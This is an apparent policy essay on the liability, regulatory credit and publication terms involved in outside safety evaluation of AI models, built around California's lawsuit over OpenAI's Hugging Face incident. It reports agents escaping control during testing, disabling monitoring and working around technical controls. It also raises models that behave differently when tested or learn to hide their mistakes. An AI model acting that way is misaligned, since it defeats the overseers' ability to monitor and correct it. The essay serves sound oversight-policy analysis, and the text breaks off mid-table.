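On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attack came from OpenAI's own testing, so the case can't settle whether an outside tester would have shielded the company. But it illustrates how a plaintiff can use a developer's existing knowledge against it.

A company is more likely to be negligent if it could have foreseen the harm. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that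 OpenAI reported those cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring, and its finding in a later research report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had called the July attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls. After saying that publicly, the company would struggle to argue that a second attack was unforeseeable.

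The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. It wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost more than the penalties under either count.

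OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also mentioned the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Warnings from outsiders can serve the same purpose. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company about harm to ChatGPT users. The claims include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Gross negligence requires something worse than ordinary carelessness, and an ignored warning can help prove it. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so keeping researchers away would help a developer less against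 that claim.

Having an intermediary run the test does little to shield a developer from liability. Once the intermediary tells the developer about a danger, the developer can't claim ignorance of it. If the intermediary keeps the details to itself, a court can still order it to hand over its records.

Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission an investigation in the hope that the legal protection for lawyers' work will keep the report secret. This can fail, and even when it works, a secret report does not build public trust. Capital One, a US bank, tried it after a data breach in 2019, but a federal court ordered the bank to give the plaintiffs a report by the security firm Mandiant because it would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway.

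A developer can also be blamed for problems it avoided finding out about. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents had escaped. He also objects that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A company that declined outside testing could similarly be accused of missing problems it should have known about.

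Whether a finding helps or hurts the developer depends largely on how the developer responds. In the earlier example of a 0.5 percent chance of a $200 million loss, an evaluator might discover the flaw responsible. If a $300,000 fix lowers the chance to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls by $800,000, for a net gain of $500,000. If the developer does nothing, and a jury would double the damages because the developer knew about the flaw, the expected loss rises from $1 million to $2 million.

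A developer that intends to fix the problems evaluators find should usually want to know about them. But no developer can fix everything, and after an accident plaintiffs will look for a warning it didn't act on. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, though that rule doesn't cover warnings received before the accident.

The lawsuit did not make OpenAI withdraw from outside testing. ITPro reported that OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators in the same week. However, OpenAI linked those agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, so it may have felt it had little choice.

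### How aviation protects safety reports

US law gives aviation safety reports a protection that AI test results lack. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, funds the system, but NASA runs it and removes names before sharing a report. The FAA's rules prevent it from using the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way.

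Airlines share much larger amounts of data through MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. In a program that began in 2007, MITRE combines flight-recorder data and employees' safety reports from many airlines and looks for dangerous patterns, such as repeated problems on the approach to one airport. The FAA sees combined results that do not identify individual airlines. Federal law also protects the reports from public records requests.

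NASA and MITRE can make these assurances because the government has limited its own power to use the information they hold. A contract between an AI developer and an evaluator offers weaker protection, since a court can order disclosure despite a promise of confidentiality.

Aviation's protection for safety reports also has limits. After a Comair flight crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and killed 49 people, a federal court required the airline to give the families' lawyers safety reports that its employees had filed. The rules protecting such reports restrict the FAA and people who request public records much more than they restrict private lawsuits.

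For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend researcher safe harbors that also cover auditors who follow established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which an injured person has nobody to hold responsible.

An aviation-style system would be a good way for developers to warn each other about testing accidents. OpenAI and Meta might have learned of Anthropic's July discovery sooner if all three had reported to the same protected body. But passengers can't use MITRE's data to find out which airline has the most near misses, and an AI version on the same terms would not let researchers publish flaws in a particular company's model.

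## Regulatory credit and legal safe harbors for developers

Ordinary liability law does little to reward developers for letting outsiders test their models, but lawmakers and regulators can reward them with regulatory credit. One form is a presumption of compliance, which lets a company point to a certificate or an approved standard instead of separately proving that it obeyed the law. Another is a legal defense that defeats or weakens a claim by someone the product has hurt. Regulators can also reduce a fine, inspect a company less often, or reserve government contracts for companies that have passed an audit.

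Regulatory credit can take the form of a lower fine, which costs the public treasury money, or a defense in court, which can leave an injured person without compensation. California lawmakers began with a nearly complete defense for developers and dropped almost all of it over about 17 months.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally required the state's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have been a defense against any claim for injury or property damage, unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, called this near total immunity because it protected negligent developers and anyone else who used the certified model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in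 certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

The committee also warned that companies using a certified model would have reason not to look for its dangers, since knowing about them could help prove intent. Developers would have had the same incentive, so although the defense would have rewarded them for one outside review, it would have discouraged them from inviting another.

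McNerney agreed to a weaker version in April 2025. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, unless the other side introduced admissible evidence to the contrary. But someone who sues for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, so the presumption might have changed the outcome of few cases.

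Lawmakers removed the presumption when they recast the certifying bodies as independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The trade association TechNet then complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). But TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had also opposed the version with the full defense. The Chamber considered terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" too vague. A defense is less useful to a company that can't tell how to qualify for it. Both groups also objected to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

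An amendment listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) restored a small part of the credit in July 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a standard identified through the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

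That clause probably adds little. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards. The clause mainly spares a developer an argument over whether the jury should hear about its audit. It could also help the plaintiff if the developer ignored what the auditor found.

To see roughly how much the credit shrank, suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of facing a $200 million lawsuit and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Its expected loss is $4 million a year. The chances of losing in the table are guesses, but the ranking of the versions should hold.

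| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit earned | Chance of losing in court | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A full defense, except for intentional misconduct | 0% | $4,000,000 |
| May 2025 | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | 35% | $500,000 |
| January 2026 | No protection in court | 40% | $0 |
| September 2026 | Relevant evidence | 38% | $200,000 |

A developer that paid $1 million a year for audits would have recovered its money only under the first version.

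Developers also have to wait for this credit. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for designating IVOs, and it is still unclear which audit standards will count in court. Hiring an IVO is voluntary. TechNet pointed out that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar but separate schemes, so a developer could pay for an audit that only some states recognize.

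The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors and gives developers no credit of its own. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a public state registry may sell or conduct these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must give the company a signed report and avoid financial or business ties that would impair their independence. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired afterward may still be reluctant to offend the company.

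### The EU Code of Practice

In the EU, a regulator gives the credit. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties, and signing it is voluntary.

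A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards are available. This is weaker than a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for companies that follow those standards. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also plans to supervise signatories more lightly, concentrating on whether they follow the Code, while other companies may receive more requests for information.

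The Code can also reduce fines. The Act allows a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount. But the Act does not specify a discount, and the Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so developers have little past practice to go on.

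Outside access is one of many commitments in the Code. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks before release, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the independent testing if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. A company may therefore be able to keep its regulatory credit without letting an outsider test a particular model.

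After release, the signatory gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market;
- the version with the fewest safeguards;
- the reasoning text of both, where it exists.

A developer can provide this access through an API or on its own premises. It publishes its selection criteria but chooses the evaluators itself. Because it can earn the credit with an in-house program, it has no particular reason under the Code to use an intermediary for selection.

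The Code also contains a researcher safe harbor. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators who receive access under the Code. It is less clear how much they would help someone who tests the public product without applying for access.

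Developers currently have to guess how much access the Commission will consider "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access (AL1) for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for even larger jumps or when the decision to release depends on the results. If the Commission adopted a scale like this, a developer could budget for the access needed to earn the credit.

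### The White House Accord

At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The article mentions no lower fine or legal defense for companies that keep these promises.

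The companies may gain continued freedom from regulation, since NPR reported that the document signaled no government rules for now. All the signatories share that benefit equally, whether their auditors examine everything or only read a few policies, and any of them could lose it because of a competitor's accident.

The Accord may also add to a company's legal risk, since an empty assessment would break a public promise, which is what the FTC accused Facebook of doing. Still, OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators suggest that such a promise can have some effect without legal credit, although OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack.

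### Credit for audits and for open-ended research

All of these arrangements favor reviews with a defined subject. SB 813 gives evidentiary value to an audit performed under an identified standard, and the Accord refers to an assessment of safety practices. A California developer would probably get no regulatory credit or legal protection for giving access to a team that wants to study how a model represents deception, with no standard to measure against.

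The EU Code's terms are more generous, because signatories must give evaluators access after a model's release and cannot punish them for publishing. But the access is for work on systemic risk, so it would usually not cover a project on whether a model copies living artists or gives worse medical answers in Swahili.

Audits are easier to credit than open-ended research because a regulator can compare an audit report with the standard and reject it if the auditor skipped something. The regulator would struggle to decide whether an open-ended project was good enough to justify a lower fine, especially if the project found nothing. If it rewarded only successful research, a developer might prefer projects likely to find minor, publishable problems.

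A regulator could instead reward the access itself by counting the researchers a developer admits, the days they get and the depth of their access, regardless of what they find. The Code's provisions for evaluators after release come closest to this. Without such a rule, credit could reduce open-ended research. If an audit may lower a developer's fine and a university program won't, the developer has a reason to move money from university programs to audits.

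Credit for audits creates business for external evaluators and accounting firms. It does much less for a university that vets researchers from elsewhere, because the university does not produce the report that a court or regulator would look at.

### When credit is worth the cost

A developer's decision changes only if the credit covers whatever part of the program's cost its other benefits do not:

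p × F × r > K − B

Here p is the chance of a fine, F is the fine, r is the reduction the company earns, K is the cost of the program, and B is the value the company gets from it anyway, such as useful research and public trust.

If a developer faces a 2 percent chance of a $300 million fine, the expected cost is $6 million, and a regulatory credit that reduces it by 30 percent is worth $1.8 million. If a researcher access program costs $5 million and has no other benefit, the developer still loses $3.2 million by running it. But if the developer already values the program at $3.5 million, the credit covers the remaining $1.5 million. Modest credit will therefore mostly influence developers who were already close to granting access.

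For the reduction to pay for the whole $5 million program, the chance of a fine would have to rise to about 5.6 percent, the fine to about $833 million, or the reduction itself to about 83 percent. Regulators control all three to some extent. A law can raise the maximum fine or increase the reduction fairly easily, but making a fine more likely requires inspectors who understand the technology.

The calculation leaves out the chance that the program prevents the violation. If outside testers helped halve the chance of a fine to 1 percent, the expected cost would fall from $6 million to $2.1 million with the discount, a saving of $3.9 million. The developer would save $3 million of that through prevention even if the regulator offered no credit.

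### Evidence from the EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a much larger discount since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation can avoid the entire portion of the fine based on the seriousness of the offense. The company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, before the government does and without a legal duty to look for it. It must then report the violation within 21 days, correct it (usually within 60 days), and prevent a recurrence. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, that portion of the fine is reduced by 75 percent. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. The EPA can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

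Such a large discount makes sense because a company that reports itself gives up its chance of escaping notice. In the example above, a company that keeps quiet has a 2 percent chance of getting caught, so its expected fine is $6 million. If it reports the violation and receives a 30 percent discount, it pays $210 million for certain. Reporting would save it money only if the discount were above 98 percent. If inspections raised the chance of getting caught to 30 percent, that threshold would fall to 70 percent.

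In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared the reporting of facilities that used the Audit Policy with the enforcement those facilities had recently faced. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. This fits the calculation, in which a discount works best when the company expects to be caught. The study was observational, though, and regulators may have focused on facilities that had more violations to report.

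Other research on the policy is mixed. Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported were typically relatively minor, and more likely to concern paperwork than those the EPA found itself. But Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted their attention away from these companies, and the results suggest this was justified.

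The Audit Policy is an imperfect guide to how a similar discount would work for AI developers. It rewards companies for examining themselves, so a factory can earn the full discount without giving outsiders access. Factories also face detailed pollution limits and inspectors who can measure their pollution, whereas frontier developers have fewer binding rules to break and their odds of a fine are harder to estimate. If Short and Toffel's result carries over, few AI developers will participate in exchange for a discount until regulators can credibly find violations themselves.

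### The risk of paying for superficial review

If a brief audit and a thorough one earn the same credit, a developer that cares only about the credit will buy the brief one. Suppose the $1.8 million credit is available for either a $1 million document review or a $5 million program of deep testing. The developer would gain $800,000 from the review and lose $3.2 million on the program.

The Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar objection to the first version of SB 813. It expected developers to do the minimum needed for a certificate, and it warned that certifiers competing for their business would have reason to lower standards. Something like this happened in finance, where US rules for decades let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and the companies issuing them chose and paid the rating agencies. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed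 in 2007 and 2008.

AI evaluators are already in a weak position, even though their work earns developers little regulatory credit. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and received four days, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, indicates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". If a four-day test had earned OpenAI a lower fine, the company would have had even less reason to offer 20 days.

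Conflicts of interest could make this worse. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its safety practices from inside the company. Accenture is also a business partner that promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. A regulator deciding how much credit to give would want to know about the partnership, though it does not show that Accenture's work will be poor.

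One answer is to scale the credit to the depth of the review. If the document review earned a 10 percent reduction, worth $600,000, and the deep testing earned 90 percent, worth $5.4 million, the developer would lose $400,000 on the first and gain $400,000 on the second. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that could serve as the scale, ranging from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to one where they can rule out any significant deception. But nobody can yet perform audits at the top two levels, so for now a regulator could vary the credit only between the lower two.

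Changing who chooses and pays the auditor may matter more. SB 813 lets an IVO accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses but prohibits fees that depend on the result. Even under this rule, an auditor may go easy on a client it wants to keep. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

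Experimental evidence supports such changes. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Repeat checks would be harder to carry out in AI because a model's dangers are harder to measure than emissions.

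The auditors also need to be inspected, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can bar them from doing those audits. SB 813 gives California's agency a smaller version of this role, with procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation over conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

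Credit should also expire. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each report to state the assumptions behind its findings and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A developer that retrained its model after an audit would then need at least a partial new review to keep its credit. That would raise the cost of participating, so a regulator might have to offer a larger reward to keep developers inviting auditors back.

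## Control over what researchers investigate and publish

A developer that accepts outside research has to decide how much control to keep over what researchers study, whom they talk to and what they publish. Readers have little reason to believe good findings about a model if its developer can suppress bad ones, but publishing a bad finding may drive away customers or help someone sue the developer.

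Suppose a hospital group will sign a $100 million contract only if it is at least 90 percent confident that a developer's safeguards work. It now puts the chance at 70 percent, and an evaluator could determine for certain whether they do. If the developer can rewrite a bad report to read like a good one, the hospital group learns nothing from a good report and doesn't sign. If the evaluator controls the text, the hospital group can trust a good report, so the developer has a 70 percent chance of winning the contract, worth $70 million on average. If the report is bad, the developer doesn't get the contract, but it wouldn't have gotten it without the report either.

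A developer that people already trust has less reason to risk an uncensored review. If the hospital group needed only 60 percent confidence, it would sign without any review. An uncensored report would then create a 30 percent chance of losing the contract, an expected loss of $30 million. Independent review is most attractive to a company that has lost the public's trust, or one that knows its safeguards are better than people think.

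### When customers treat silence as bad news

In theory, developers may voluntarily publish even fairly bad results. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that staying silent can hurt a seller more than disclosing a mediocre result.

In a simple example, developers' models receive safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers know that every developer has its score. If nobody published, customers would assume that each model had the average score, 50, so every developer with a higher score would publish. Customers would then infer that the remaining developers had scored below 50, with an average of 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 would now publish too, and the assumed average would fall to 12.5. This would continue until only a developer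 that scored 0 had nothing to gain from publishing.

This only works if publishing is cheap and customers can check that a published score is genuine. Customers also have to know that the developer has a score, and draw the right conclusion if the developer doesn't publish it.

With AI models, outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run. Ronald Dye analyzed this kind of uncertainty in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In the example, if a share p of developers have tested their models and customers can't tell which ones, developers will hide any score below

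t = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The cutoff t is also the score customers assume when a developer says nothing. If half the developers have tested, t is about 41. A developer that scored 30 can keep quiet, and customers will think it may not have run the test. Even if 90 percent have tested, developers that scored below about 24 can hide their scores.

A developer can also run several tests and publish only the best result. If an unsafe model has a 50 percent chance of passing any one test, and the results are independent, it has a 94 percent chance of passing at least one of four. One published pass then means very little unless readers know about the other three tests.

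People also tend to be too trusting when others disclose nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants decided whether to reveal a number to others, who then guessed it. Those participants often hid low numbers, and the guessers were not skeptical enough when they saw no number.

AI developers have often decided where and how outside researchers' findings appear. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. If OpenAI leaves out a finding, readers of the system card can't tell whether it was irrelevant, confidential or embarrassing.

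### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

An intermediary may have its own reasons to disclose little, so hiring one does not guarantee fuller disclosure. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that has no competitors and can observe a product's quality perfectly. The certifier announces its fee and what it will reveal, and sellers then decide whether to pay. Lizzeri found that the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

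If every product is worth selling, the certifier may not need to reveal that much. For example, products might be worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, spread evenly. The certifier charges slightly less than $50 and certifies every product whose seller pays. Buyers offer $50, the average value, for a certified product and assume that an uncertified one is worthless. Every seller pays, although buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificate. If the certifier published each product's exact value instead, sellers of poor products would not pay, and the certifier would earn less.

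Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Competition may not have this effect in AI, because Lizzeri's certifiers set their own terms, while AI evaluators have to negotiate with the company that controls the model. If several evaluators want access to the same model, the developer can pick the one that asks for the least freedom.

Fees matter less to some AI evaluators than they do to Lizzeri's certifier. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. But METR still needs developers to give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

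### What METR and Redwood could see and publish

In early 2026, METR tried a method that separated its conclusions from the companies' confidential facts. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning text, along with information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR then wrote the public report itself. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

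METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was less orderly. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, initially had two days at OpenAI's offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the work grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts (records of what the agents had done) only on the last visit.

Even six days was short for the amount of material. Mother Jones reported that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer can therefore limit an inquiry by allowing too little time to read what it provides, even if it hides nothing.

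OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI had eventually provided.

According to Reuters, the researchers also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. This worry is understandable, but it means an evaluator may soften a report even when its contract gives it full control of the conclusions. Unlike redactions, omissions made for this reason aren't visible to readers.

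METR and Redwood carried out a separate review at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The publication terms were much more restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. If a topic was missing, readers therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed it or the researchers had not examined it. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more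 transparent.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' letter

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

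OpenAI also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, but developers could protect sensitive information. Agreeing on the scope in advance makes it harder to give assessors employee-like access. An employee who notices something strange in a training record can usually ask a colleague about it the same day, but an assessor may first have to negotiate a change of scope.

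Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter called for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. It also argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported.

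Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explained why evaluators wanted such broad access. Outside testers usually examined the final version of a model shortly before release. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argued that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It gave three reasons for going further:

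- some of the worst accidents could happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release;
- the danger often depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model;
- a model may recognize that someone is testing it and behave differently.

The second reason matters most for control over scope. A researcher can't assess a company's monitoring by prompting a model. They need access to the company's systems and employees, so the developer controls how much they can assess by choosing which ones they may consult.

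### Anthropic's agreement with Faculty

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's work as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Their existing partnership, announced in December 2025, includes a joint business group. As Tom's Guide noted, the evaluators objected to this kind of relationship in their letter.

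In October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Anthropic told Reuters that outside evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, evaluation criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides established a working relationship.

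If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it could both pay for Faculty's report and decide whether to approve it. A favorable report would then be hard to trust, however careful Faculty's staff were. Anthropic considers the approval right most necessary for new evaluators, but that is where it is least useful to the public, because a new evaluator hasn't yet shown that it will criticize the company and readers need other evidence of its independence.

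Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR had already reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment that September. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text and so could reject Anthropic's edits. Readers of the finished summary can't tell from it what the two sides discussed.

### The October talks over editorial control

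The terms that developers sought in private negotiations in October were more restrictive than the public pledges. Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as recently as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions with independent evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

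The two companies said they wanted control mainly to protect trade secrets, and they also considered having their own staff watch embedded teams at work. But readers may need the information the companies want to protect in order to judge a risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a particular way of rewarding a model during training teaches it to hide its mistakes. The exact reward scheme could help a competitor, but other researchers can't check the finding without it. A developer could ask to remove the scheme from the report either to protect a trade secret or to conceal the problem.

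Contracts have given developers considerable power in disputes over publication. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often demand such terms from suppliers, but suppliers, unlike evaluators, aren't usually expected to tell the public whether a customer's products are dangerous.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

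During these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On October 1, the company said an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (AFP, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). AFP reported that this included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI.

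Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. On October 8, he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, even though talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

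Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

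OpenAI's research leaders said publicly the next day that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI forgave good-faith mistakes. They added that the company was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to them.

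The public statements don't show who is right. OpenAI did not describe the breach in detail, and it may have good reasons to keep an employment matter private. But the dismissals could affect outside research even if they were justified. Wang warned that employees would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. An employee who isn't sure what OpenAI punished has a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible, even if OpenAI has no right to redact what the evaluators publish.

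In a post quoted by thezvi, Balesni wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in scope and access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

### The November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. The four organizations received quite different terms, some of which are still unclear.

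| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
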